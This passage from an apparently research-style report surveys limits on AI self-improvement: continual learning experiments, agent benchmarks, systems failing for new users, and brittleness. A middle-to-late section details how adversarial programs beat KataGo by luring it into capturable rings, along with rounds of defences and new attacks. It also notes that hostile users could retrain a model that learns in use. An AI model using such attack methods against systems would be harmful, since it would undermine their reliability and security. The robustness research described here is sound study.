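*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study led from the University of California, Berkeley, compares the two approaches. The researchers tested eight methods on one model, Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, giving it training data in several stages. Two methods only rewrite the model's instructions. GEPA evolves a prompt by trial and error, and ACE edits a running list of advice. Four change all the weights, by imitating examples or by various kinds of reinforcement. The remaining two compress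 material into a small component or use test-time training. After each stage, the researchers tested the model on every stage to see what it had gained and lost.

In the first setting, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised the financial score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only SDFT, which trains the model on new examples while keeping it close to its earlier behaviour, ended with every score at or above the untrained model's. An answer in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been confusion about formats.

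GEPA also had to carry one prompt through all three subjects, a handicap that a practical system could avoid. Software that kept separate instructions for finance and biology, and loaded whichever it needed, should forget much less.

In the second setting, the researchers used changes between monthly copies of Wikipedia to test whether the model could learn new facts without losing unchanged ones. In the main experiment, SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. According to an appendix, most of this drop came from two problems with the test. Many of the supposed changes were just reformatted names or reordered lists, and the scoring gave no partial credit. After the researchers corrected both problems, scores on unchanged facts stayed roughly flat. But SDFT and ordinary fine-tuning also learned almost none of the new facts, and the two best methods, which train on the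 model's own scored answers, only improved from 0.17 to about 0.22. Each stage adjusted the weights only about 16 times, which is very little training for 500 facts.

The third setting was forecasting whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. Training covered successive years from 2015 to 2020. SDFT's accuracy on future years increased to about 62%, while the accuracy of GEPA, ACE and the reinforcement-learning method GRPO fell. With only 50 test reports per year, luck alone typically moves a yearly score by about 7 points, so this is weak evidence that SDFT learned something lasting.

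In the last setting, which was closest to real work, an agent carried out a chain of linked steps in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Advice accumulated by ACE raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-weight model's rate from zero to 40.0%, but the fine-tuned model completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

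The Berkeley researchers conclude that prompts alone are insufficient in most settings, but Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*. They gave a 9-billion-weight model 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. They presented the tasks in each environment one at a time, in five different orders, and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. An agent that learned nothing succeeded 28.8% of the time. Updating the weights with GRPO raised this to 37.0%, keeping transcripts of past successes in the input raised it to 49.4%, and doing both raised it to 51.6%. A second way of updating the weights, in which the model imitates a copy of itself that has seen the feedback, lowered the average slightly, to 27.1%.

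The two studies differ mostly in their tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues kept the agent in one environment for 21 to 44 tasks, so what it learned about the database or the code stayed useful, and much of it fit in the input. The Berkeley stages moved between unrelated subjects or covered years of company reports, with up to 37 million tokens of training text. Context can therefore be enough when the lessons concern one environment, fit in the input, and can be put into words. Changing the weights works better when the experience is too large for the input, or when a skill consists of many small adjustments that nobody can describe.

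Mirtaheri and colleagues also found a weakness in relying on transcripts. The agent looked things up less often, which saved time, but it also stopped checking its work. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. Adding GRPO restored much of the checking. However, the transcripts contained no general advice, and a stored instruction to test every answer might have had the same effect with less computation.

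### Agents on long streams of work

The newest benchmarks test commercial agents on sequences of related jobs. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level before attempting the next. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can keep notes and reusable procedures. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code with the Opus 5 model, cleared 47.67% of the levels and finished all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cleared 33.17% of the levels. Across the 17 systems, feedback and a second attempt added a median of 5.3 percentage points.

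The benchmark's designers take these results as a sign that current agents are poor at learning from experience, but the headline scores can't show whether the best system learned nothing or learned a lot and met harder levels later on. An agent that learned nothing and had a constant 76% chance of passing any level it reached would clear about 47% of the levels and finish about 25% of the tasks, almost the same as the best system.

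A benchmark can isolate learning by running the same agent with and without its earlier experience. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) uses five sequences of 100 jobs to compare agents that keep a growing collection of skills with agents that start each job fresh. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies a similar idea to machine-learning research, measuring how experience from earlier jobs changes later ones. Each job is a full cycle of forming a hypothesis, writing code and running experiments, so this test comes closest to the kind of learning the self-improvement loop would need.

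Elaborate memory software does not always help. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite results from another 2026 benchmark, Continual Learning Bench, in which replaying an agent's raw history could beat systems designed for memory.

### Do any released models update their weights in use?

According to Transformer, the weights of frontier models still stayed frozen after release as of January 2026, and Claude's apparent memory was a separate database that the model could consult. But Mirtaheri and colleagues describe a system, CLaaS, that does update a deployed agent's weights from its own experience.

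Some commercial products with narrower uses come close to learning while they work. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025 the company reported that it was training this model on whether users accepted its suggestions. It released new versions several times a day. Each version had fixed weights, but users' responses in the morning could affect the version in use by the evening. Social-media recommendation systems have adapted to user behaviour in a similar way for years.

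Forgetting is not the only reason companies keep a general model fixed. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says in the company's article that static weights are a basis for trust, because a model that worked yesterday should work today. If a model learned from every conversation, hostile users could train it to misbehave. The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos in January 2026 that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid once the model had changed. Models therefore don't learn in use partly because developers have chosen not to let them, so the absence of such products is weaker evidence that the technical problem is unsolved.

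### Is this a major missing ability?

Patel made the best-known case for the importance of continual learning in a June 2025 essay. He compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake, writing instructions about what went wrong, and handing them to the next student. No instructions would be good enough, because people learn an instrument by playing it. Patel argued that most office work is partly like this, because employees are useful for their ability to build up context, notice their own failures, and pick up small improvements as they practise. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast later that year that the lack of continual learning is a serious obstacle.

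Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". He has also argued that nothing in principle prevents an input window of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks a solution may be unnecessary, because he expects larger systems with better tools to become indistinguishable from ones that learn as people do.

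In December 2025, Patel expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, but that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. The experiments of 2026 fit his forecast better than Douglas's, since no method did well in all four of the Berkeley settings. But that evidence comes from a small model with short training, and Anthropic may know of better results that it hasn't published.

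In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that compares a model with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both got zero for storing long-term memories. The definition treats long inputs and external search as workarounds that hide the missing ability, so a system with excellent notes could still score zero for memory storage. GPT-5 is also an old model by the standards of late 2026.

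*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) similarly objects that "learning" is the wrong word for in-context learning because it leaves no permanent change in the model. That is a reasonable definition of learning in a model, but for self-improvement what matters is whether the whole system does better next time. An agent whose success rate rises from 28.8% to 49.4% because of its transcripts has improved in that sense. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* proposes testing whether a system can revise outdated beliefs, combine a new fact with what it already knew, and bring the fact up when it is only implicitly relevant. This is a more useful test than where the information is stored.

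It is also unclear whether a learner should keep everything it learns. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual assumption that an ideal model would perform as if it had trained on all its tasks at once. When the world changes, some old knowledge becomes an obstacle. A self-improving system would often face this problem, since each better model makes some earlier findings about how to train models obsolete.

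### Stop, slow or narrow?

Forgetting and loss of plasticity need not stop self-improvement, because developers can train a new model instead of training the same one forever. Dohare and colleagues describe retraining from scratch on old and new data together as the most common way to incorporate substantial new data. This is an extreme form of replay. It avoids forgetting for the same reason that training on A and B together did in the two-weight example, and a new network starts with its full plasticity.

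Each new model can also learn from its predecessors' work, since the training data can include the code that earlier agents wrote, the experiments they ran, and their successful solutions to research problems. Findings can also change the training procedure. If an agent discovers a better setting for weight decay, for example, every later model benefits without having to remember the discovery. Lessons can therefore improve the research process even when a model's weights are fixed, as long as someone or something records and tests them.

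Retraining makes the loop slower. If a laboratory trains a new model every six months, the average wait between learning a lesson and starting to train on it is three months. Agents can use the lesson from notes in the meantime, which suits a research laboratory fairly well because its agents work on the same code for a long time and can share files. The delay is more serious for judgement that comes from months of practice and is hard to write down, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. The next model would have to learn that from many recorded attempts, in addition to the expert-built environments that reinforcement learning already needs.

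A model that learned efficiently while it worked could greatly shorten this delay. Patel has pointed out that copies of such a model could work in every part of the economy at once and pool what they learned, and he thinks the result might amount to a superintelligence even without further progress in algorithms. Developers would first have to combine what the copies learned in one set of weights without the lessons interfering with one another. This is the forgetting problem on a much larger scale, and the difficulty of merging even document adapters suggests that it will be hard to solve.

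Until then, the limitation mainly narrows where AI systems are useful. A laboratory can record its research and train on it, but much of what an employee learns at a hospital or a law firm is confidential or never written down, so it doesn't reach the next model. When a company replaces a model, users may even lose some of the old model's adaptations. AI systems could therefore become very good at AI research while still working like a capable new employee with only their predecessor's notes in most other places.

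## Why does a system that works for one user often fail for another?

Even a model that retained everything it learned would still be used by people it had not learned from. What it learned from earlier users can fail to transfer to these people in two ways.

Sometimes a new user's data differs from the data the system learned from, even though the right answer is the same. When two people pinch thumb and forefinger, a wrist sensor records different signals because their muscles differ and the sensor never sits in quite the same place. In other cases the data is the same, but the right answer depends on the user. Two people can reasonably tag the same film differently, one as "dark comedy" and the other as "violence".

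Training on more people helps with unfamiliar signals, because a new user is then more likely to resemble somebody in the training data, but it doesn't resolve differences in taste. If 60% of users prefer one tag for a film and 40% prefer another, a system whose only input is the film will satisfy at most 60% of them, however many films and users it trained on. To do better, it has to compute f(x, h) instead of f(x), where x is the film and h is information about the user, such as the tags they chose before.

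Users of most products phrase requests differently and leave out different details, and their phones hold different messages, songs and saved posts.

### Testing on people the system already knows

One dataset in *EMG-FM-BENCH* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) consists of leg-muscle recordings, and the task is to tell whether a person has a history of knee injury, so all the recordings from one person have the same label. Suppose 20 people, half of them with an old injury, supply 100 recordings each, and a researcher holds out a random fifth of the recordings for testing. A model could get every test recording right by recognising whose leg it is and recalling that person's label, but it would then do no better than chance on a new person.

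When the same people appear in both the training and test data, a model can score higher by using what it learned about them in particular. Leave-one-user-out testing removes this advantage. With 20 people, the researcher trains a model on data from 19, tests it on the twentieth, and repeats this until each person has been the test case once. The final score is the mean of the 20 results. This takes 20 training runs, so some studies instead test on a fixed group of people left out of training, which takes only one.

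The 20 separate results are at least as useful as their mean. If a system works 95% of the time for nine users and 45% of the time for a tenth, its average of 90% sounds only slightly imperfect, but the tenth user would probably stop using it. Simon and Chetouani (2026) complain in *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* that studies of emotion and stress mostly report only the average.

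### Muscle signals and brain signals

Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles through sensors on the skin. Wu and colleagues tested nine configurations of foundation models, which developers pretrain on broad data for reuse in many tasks. They fine-tuned each configuration separately on each of 19 public datasets of gestures and leg movements. They then compared its accuracy on new recordings from people in its training data with its accuracy on recordings from people outside that data.

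Accuracy was lower for the new people in 141 of the 171 combinations, and the average drop was 11.1 percentage points. Macro-F1, a score that gives rare gestures the same weight as common ones, fell by 14.9 points. Chronos-2-B, one of the better models, fell from 56.5% accuracy to 43.8%. BRANT had the smallest drop, but its accuracy on familiar people was only 22.8%, which left little room for it to fall.

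Accuracy also varied widely between users in the leave-one-user-out tests. The standard deviation across users was 5.5 points in the typical dataset. For one model on a set of rock-paper-scissors gestures, it was 21.7 points, so two ordinary users could differ by 40 points.

Five labelled examples of each gesture from the new group raised macro-F1 by 6.3 points on average, recovering about two fifths of the loss. Because the examples came from the group as a whole, the experiment doesn't show how much a person would gain by recording five of their own, though the gain could well be larger.

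The choice of models probably makes the results look worse than they need to. Eight of the nine were trained on general collections of time series, and the ninth on recordings from inside the brain. Pretraining added only 3.3 points of accuracy over training the same architecture from scratch. The results show that general pretraining does not remove the differences between bodies, but a model trained on muscle recordings from thousands of people might do much better.

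Electroencephalography (EEG) measures brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, and a brain-computer interface (BCI) turns such signals into commands, for example to steer a wheelchair. *On using AI for EEG-based BCI applications* (Barbera, Burger and colleagues, 2025) reviews what can change between training and use. The person and the headset may be different, the room may be noisier than the laboratory, and the user's own brain activity can change with practice. Developers have built foundation models for EEG to handle this variety, but the review concludes that strong evidence for them is still lacking, mainly because data is so scarce. If one second from one electrode counts as a token, the public datasets for six common tasks total about 1.1 billion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 language model on 15 trillion tokens, over 13,000 times as many.

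Brain-computer interfaces have therefore traditionally needed calibration, in which each new user repeats set mental tasks while the system collects labelled examples. Transfer learning shortens this by reusing data from earlier users. *A probabilistic approach for calibration time reduction in hybrid EEG–fTCD brain–computer interfaces* describes a system that combines EEG with ultrasound measurements of blood flow in the brain. The system trains on a few recordings from the new user, together with data from the earlier users whose signals are most similar. With a tenth of the available data, it distinguished an imagined movement on the right side from rest with 80.6% accuracy, and an imagined right movement from a left one with 69.2% accuracy. Guessing would score 50%, so the system still made many mistakes.

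A team at the University of Texas at Austin went further and dropped the separate calibration session. The team trained a decoder on a single expert and let it adjust itself while 18 healthy volunteers played a balancing game and a racing game (Dolan, 2024, *Brain-computer interface utilizes AI to adapt to users*). This shows only that a decoder can start from one person and become usable for others, because the volunteers may have adjusted too. McFarland and Wolpaw (2018) argue in *Brain–computer interface use is a skill that user and system acquire together* that people learn to produce signals the system can read.

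### Patients in a different trial

The people in a single study usually share a laboratory, a device and a set of procedures, so even leave-one-user-out testing can overestimate how well a system will work for users elsewhere. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Adam Chekroud and colleagues tested models on whole clinical trials left out of training. They used data from five trials to train models to predict which patients with schizophrenia would improve on antipsychotic drugs. A model predicted outcomes well within the trial it was trained on but did no better than chance on patients from other trials, even when it was trained on several trials pooled together.

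Chekroud's result is a reason not to assume that training on more people will always solve the problem. If the outcome depends on factors that vary between clinics and that nobody has recorded, data from more patients will still lack them.

Maike Richter and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Molecular Psychiatry* in 2025. Their model used five inputs, including general functioning and neuroticism, to predict the severity of depression in nine outside samples, with an average correlation of 0.60. But it predicted how ill people were at the time, which is easier than predicting how somebody will respond to a drug weeks later. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that a model works well on new groups of people when the link between its inputs and the outcome is much the same in every group.

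### The same task in another person's words

Language-model agents depend on what a user writes. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by keeping 74 website tasks fixed, such as ordering food or comparing products, and changing only who asked. The 44 invented users came from four groups: experts, older people, young adults, and busy people working to a deadline. A language model used a 37-attribute profile of each user to rewrite the original instruction as that person might have put it. The new version could be vaguer, leave out a requirement or add a condition. The agent saw only this version and could ask up to five questions, which the same language model answered as that user.

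The test covered nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Mean task completion, the share of the original requirements that the agent met, fell from 0.689 on the original instructions to 0.441 on the rewritten ones. It was highest for experts' requests, at 0.504, and lowest for older users' requests, at 0.402. Each model's score fell by 28% to 45%, and models that scored higher on the original instructions did not lose a clearly smaller share. General progress may therefore raise scores for everyone without closing the gap between original and rewritten instructions.

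The headline figure overstates how badly the agents served these users. In 11.2% of the cases that lost points, the user had asked to see a draft or to finish the job personally, so the agent was right to stop, but the scoring program counted this as a failure. In another 17.1%, the agent missed only requirements that the user had never mentioned. In the largest share, 59.9%, the agent worked on what the user had asked for but got something wrong.

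It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the users and how much from rewording itself, because the baseline is the original benchmark instruction. The difference of about 10 points between experts and older users is better evidence that the person matters. The users were also simulated, and Li and colleagues cite a study with 451 real people in which simulated users were wordier, more polite and more complete in their first message. Real requests might therefore leave out even more, though real people may also notice and correct mistakes that simulated users let pass.

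Two obvious remedies failed. Giving GPT-6 Astra the user's profile slightly lowered its score on information tasks and slightly raised it on tasks that required an action, though the increase was within the margin of error. Forcing it to ask a question before acting lowered completion from 0.434 to 0.421. The agents often asked about the wrong thing, and only 24% of their 609 questions across the main experiment concerned a requirement the user had left out.

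### The same request on another person's phone

Agents that operate a phone also have to deal with whatever is already on it. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, 2026) introduces PAIR, which fills ten simulated apps with content that matches a user's interests while keeping the buttons and menus the same. Six agents each attempted 120 tasks for each of ten simulated users. They succeeded about 50% of the time on average, but each agent completed only 17% to 26% of the tasks for all ten users.

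If success depended only on the task, about half of the tasks would have worked for every user. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, about one task in a thousand would have worked for every user. The agents' results lie between these extremes. Some tasks are reliably easy, but many others work for one user and fail for the next. Some of this inconsistency may come from randomness in the agents, which can fail on a screen they handled correctly a moment before.

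The average success rate per user ranged from 43.8% to 53.1%, but much of that 9.3-point gap could be due to chance. If the attempts were independent, we would expect a gap of nearly 6 points between the best and worst of ten equally easy users with 720 attempts each.

The agents' success rate was about 12 percentage points lower for individual steps on screens with personal content than for steps on screens that look the same for everybody. A typical mistake was to open a post with a similar title before scrolling far enough to reach the right one. Part of this gap might not be due to personalisation, because picking an item from a long list is harder than pressing a standard button. But even among steps that required finding something in personal material, the agents did worse when the item came from the user's own content than when it was the same for all users.

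### What users lose in an upgrade

A system that has learned to suit one person can stop suiting them when the company replaces the underlying model. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied small language models that run on a phone, each with a personal adapter trained on its owner's history. The task was to predict which of 15 tags a user would give a film. When the researchers replaced the personalised model with its successor and a general-purpose adapter, accuracy fell by 15.4 points in one upgrade and 12.1 points in another. In the first, 18 of the 19 users were worse off.

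The old adapter doesn't fit a successor model with different layers. Even after a minor update that kept the same architecture, copying the adapter over lowered the score by 7.2 points and changed 23% of the answers that had been right.

Retraining on the user's own past choices more than made up for the loss, but those choices may not be stored on the phone. Chen's team therefore had the old personalised model tag the films still stored there, and trained the new adapter to imitate it. This preserved the earlier accuracy and took 38 minutes and 20% of the battery on one recent phone. Losing the personalisation is avoidable, at least for a narrow task like this one. If AI systems speed up the development of new models, users' models will be replaced more often, and an efficient way to carry preferences over will matter more.

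### Systems that work for strangers

A wristband from Meta is the best evidence that differences between users' bodies need not be an obstacle. Patrick Kaifosh, Thomas Reardon and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2025. It reads muscle signals and works for new users without calibration. People who were not in the training data could write at 20.9 words per minute by moving their fingers as if they were holding a pen. Differences between people still mattered, since adjusting the model to the individual improved handwriting recognition by a further 16%.

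Meta collected its training data from thousands of people, while the hand and arm datasets in EMG-FM-Bench have about 33 people each. Meta also controlled the hardware, which removes one source of variation, and its users could see the results and adjust their movements. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the drop in performance on new users occurs because most models learn from so few people.

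Park and colleagues found the same on a small scale with phone agents. Fine-tuning a model on examples from eight simulated users raised its success rate on ten unseen users from 47.5% to 55.1%, but lowered the share of tasks that worked for all ten from 22.5% to 20.0%. They then added reinforcement learning that compared the agent's attempts at the same task for different users and rewarded it for completing the steps that involved personal content. This raised the success rate to 64.5% and the share of tasks that worked for all ten to 27.5%. Training with eight users instead of one added 8 to 10 points. With only two or five users, longer training made the results worse.

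Differences in taste need another approach, because more data about other people doesn't reveal what a particular person likes. *MoF* (Park, 2026) trains a set of small scoring networks that all users share. Without further training for each new user, the system determines from the person's past choices which networks to rely on, then uses them to select useful examples from that history and to pick among a language model's candidate answers. After training on 100 people, it tagged films correctly for 1,000 others 57.7% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the language model alone and 50.8% for a simpler method that looks up four relevant past choices.

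*HYPERHARNESS* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read a new user's history and write a short program that selects which records to consult for each request and how to use them. The method came first in seven of nine comparisons and second in the other two. In its most favourable comparison, it scored 54.5 and the best alternative scored 48.6.

Past data can also help with bodily signals. Simon and Chetouani improved stress detection by about 4 points by comparing each new wristband recording with earlier, unlabelled ones from the same person. Their dataset had only 15 people, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

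Methods that start from a user's history do little for someone who has just signed up or who doesn't want the system to keep a record.

### Does self-improving AI have to suit everyone?

Systems that work for one user but fail for another are still unlikely to stop AI from improving itself, because a laboratory has few staff and can train the next system on all their requests and the outcomes. A system that does AI research could get steadily better at designing models while still struggling to book a train for a retired person.

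Differences between users could mislead a self-improvement loop when it judges whether a new model is better. In PersonaCUABench, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the best models on the original instructions but came seventh out of nine on older users' requests. A developer who compared two versions of a model only on standard instructions might release the one that serves older users worse. The loop would still run, but it would select models that work better for people whose requests resemble benchmark instructions.

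Poor transfer can also slow the loop indirectly, by reducing the money available for training. Training runs are expensive, and much of the money comes from customers or from investors who expect future customers. If an agent does well in a demonstration but badly for a large minority of a company's employees, the company will buy less of it or spend months adapting it. Methods such as those of Park and Tan make adaptation cheaper, so the slowdown may be modest where users have long digital histories.

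The limitation is a stronger objection to claims of generality, because superintelligence, as defined at the start, covers almost all intellectual work, and much of that work involves dealing with particular people, such as teaching a child, treating a patient or advising a client. It would be unfair to expect a system to succeed instantly with every stranger, since human professionals also need time to get to know somebody. But professionals usually notice when their first impression was wrong, and the agents that asked about the wrong requirement did not.

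A capable AI researcher could improve the algorithms for all of this, but it couldn't produce the data from people on its own. Meta had to recruit thousands of volunteers to wear wristbands, and a better model of how patients respond to drugs would need new trials that take months or years. Progress in these areas would still depend on how fast people can collect data, even if the software improved very quickly.

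## Why do capable systems still break on small or unfamiliar changes?

Besides unfamiliar users, systems encounter new hospital scanners, redesigned websites, and familiar questions in different words. The word "brittleness" covers three problems. Under distribution shift, the data in use differs from the training data, without anyone trying to make the system fail. In an adversarial attack, somebody searches for inputs that make the system fail. A system can also be inconsistent, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing at the same task when nothing has changed.

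These problems need different remedies. More varied training data helps with distribution shift but may still leave many weaknesses for an attacker to exploit. Retrying helps an agent that fails at random one time in five, but not one that always fails on a particular input.

### Shortcut learning

Much of the damage from distribution shift comes from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that predicts the answer in its training data but not elsewhere. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two. The networks could identify where an image came from almost perfectly, which was useful for predicting pneumonia in this collection but had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. In three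 of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data.

Training favours such cues because it only reduces the average error on the training data. If a cue and the real sign of disease nearly always agree there, relying on either gives nearly the same error, and the model often learns the simpler one first. In a standard yes/no classifier, the adjustment from each example is proportional to the remaining error. A model that is guessing gives the right answer a probability of 50%, so the error is 0.5. Once the cue raises that probability to 99%, the error is 0.01, and the example adjusts the model towards the real sign only a fiftieth as much. Examples in which the cue fails still cause large adjustments, but they may be too rare to matter.

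A test on data from the same source won't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there too. Researchers have to use test data in which the cue doesn't predict the answer, such as a set with equal shares of healthy and sick patients from every hospital. This works well once somebody has identified the cue.

A cue can also stop working over time. In 2008 Google researchers found that searches about flu tracked its spread, and built a model to predict outbreaks. By 2013 the model was overestimating flu by a factor of two, and Google dropped it in 2015. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, attributes the failure at least partly to changes in how people searched, some of them caused by Google's own changes to its product. CSET adds that machine-learning systems are often bad at detecting such changes, which makes them worse than a system that raises an alarm when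 it fails.

Large language models have an advantage here, since fewer things are unfamiliar to a model trained on trillions of words. But some situations are so rare that even an enormous training set hardly contains them. The game of Go provides an unusually clear example.

### The superhuman Go program that lost to a bad player

In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory, and they capture an opponent's group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure then explores possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

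Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the network for its likely moves, but had no access to the weights. When KataGo played without search, the first version won by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. Training this version took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

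The researchers blocked the trick with a fixed rule and trained again. The new opponent, which they call the cyclic adversary, formed a small group of stones and let KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones then formed a ring, which the adversary surrounded in turn. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, explains that KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not detect the danger. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14% of KataGo's compute. It otherwise played so badly that it lost to human amateurs. Human experts could also learn the trick and beat KataGo and several other top programs without a computer's help.

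The likely reason is that two copies of KataGo playing each other hardly ever produced such rings. A rule of thumb for judging whether a group is safe could therefore be wrong about rings for millions of games with almost no effect on the results. More search didn't solve the problem. With 10 million visits per move, KataGo still lost 72% of its games, presumably because the search uses the same mistaken judgement to choose which continuations to explore.

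KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of practice games from ring positions, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. This stopped the original adversary. But *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that a newly trained adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The developer added positions from the new attack as well, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that another adversary then beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. They also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo could be induced to give away two stones for nothing in a position where the rule against repeating the board then stopped it from taking a stone back.

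Tseng's team tried two defences of its own. In the first, an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against them, over nine rounds. The final version lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against, but a further attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, using about a quarter of the compute used for the defence. The second defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the design behind language models. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. A newly trained attacker beat the transformer version in 78% of games.

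The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round experiment at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Stopping any fixed attack took little compute, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The obstacle is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. *Position* (2025), a paper on guarantees of robustness, describes a similar cycle in machine learning generally, in which each defence stops a particular attack and a new attack then gets around it.

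*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 conference paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues, reports better results from alternating convolutional and transformer layers. The original adversary beat this mixed network in 24% of games, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional one trained on the same human games, so the design evidently matters. But the 720 test games started from only 24 openings, and the researchers didn't train a new adversary. The transformer program of Tseng and colleagues had lost just 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, so resisting a known attack is weak evidence that a program is safe against new ones.

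In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in an exhibition match, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 18 points. The match provides little evidence about adversarial weaknesses, because the reports describe ordinary territorial play and no ring trick. Shin said before the match that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", and afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with two stones. His one defeat also shows that people have trouble with unfamiliar moves. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that the program's second move was probably a slight mistake, but it made a month of Shin's preparation useless. Unlike KataGo against the rings, Shin adapted and won the next two games.

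KataGo can therefore be extremely strong on average and still lose to a bad player. In most settings, nobody uses thousands of hours of computing to search for a system's worst mistake, so the results are more relevant to security than to everyday work.

### Altered and reworded problems

Researchers give language models a milder version of this test by changing familiar problems. A model that has learned a method should do about as well with new numbers, but one that has memorised an answer or a typical solution may fail.

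In 2025 Aryan Gulati and colleagues took problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students, and used a program to change the constants and variable names in 100 of them. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model they tested, solved 41.9% of the originals but scored 19.6 points lower on the altered versions. The same year, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues changed 279 hard school-competition problems just enough that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on these, and some models applied the old method anyway. This drop may have occurred because the altered problems were harder. Memorisation is the better explanation for the drop on the Putnam problems, since changing the constants mostly preserves their difficulty.

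All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones have clearly overcome much of the problem in mathematics. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The problems were new, so memorised solutions would have helped less than they do on old problems with changed constants.

Rewording is a different kind of change because it alters only the description of a task. A Princeton group that includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested its effect as part of a broader study of agents, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. The latest models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The 165 tasks in GAIA require web browsing, file handling and several steps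 of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline customers' requests and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

For every task, a language model wrote five new versions of the instructions with the same meaning, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". The measure was the agent's success rate on these versions divided by its rate on the original wording. In separate runs, tools were made to fail with a probability of 20%, or the data they returned was renamed and rearranged.

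Most models coped well with the broken tools and rearranged data, which suggests that newer agents have learned to retry a failed request or work around it. Rewording caused more trouble, though how much varied a lot between models. The latest models generally handled it better, but only modestly. The researchers acknowledge that the tool faults may have been easy, so the near-perfect scores don't show that agents can handle every change in their software.

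The much larger drop in PersonaCUABench isn't directly comparable, because its simulated users could also leave out requirements. Together, the two studies suggest that current models handle a reworded request fairly well but an incomplete one much worse.

### Doing the same task five times

Rabanser's team also ran every task five times without changing anything. Even then, agents often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on the next.

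Part of the reason is that language models usually choose each token at random from a list of likely ones. The researchers turned off this random choice where they could, but some variation remained. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of addition can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. The difference occasionally changes which token is most likely. The agent then continues from a different word, perhaps opens a different web page, and reaches a different answer.

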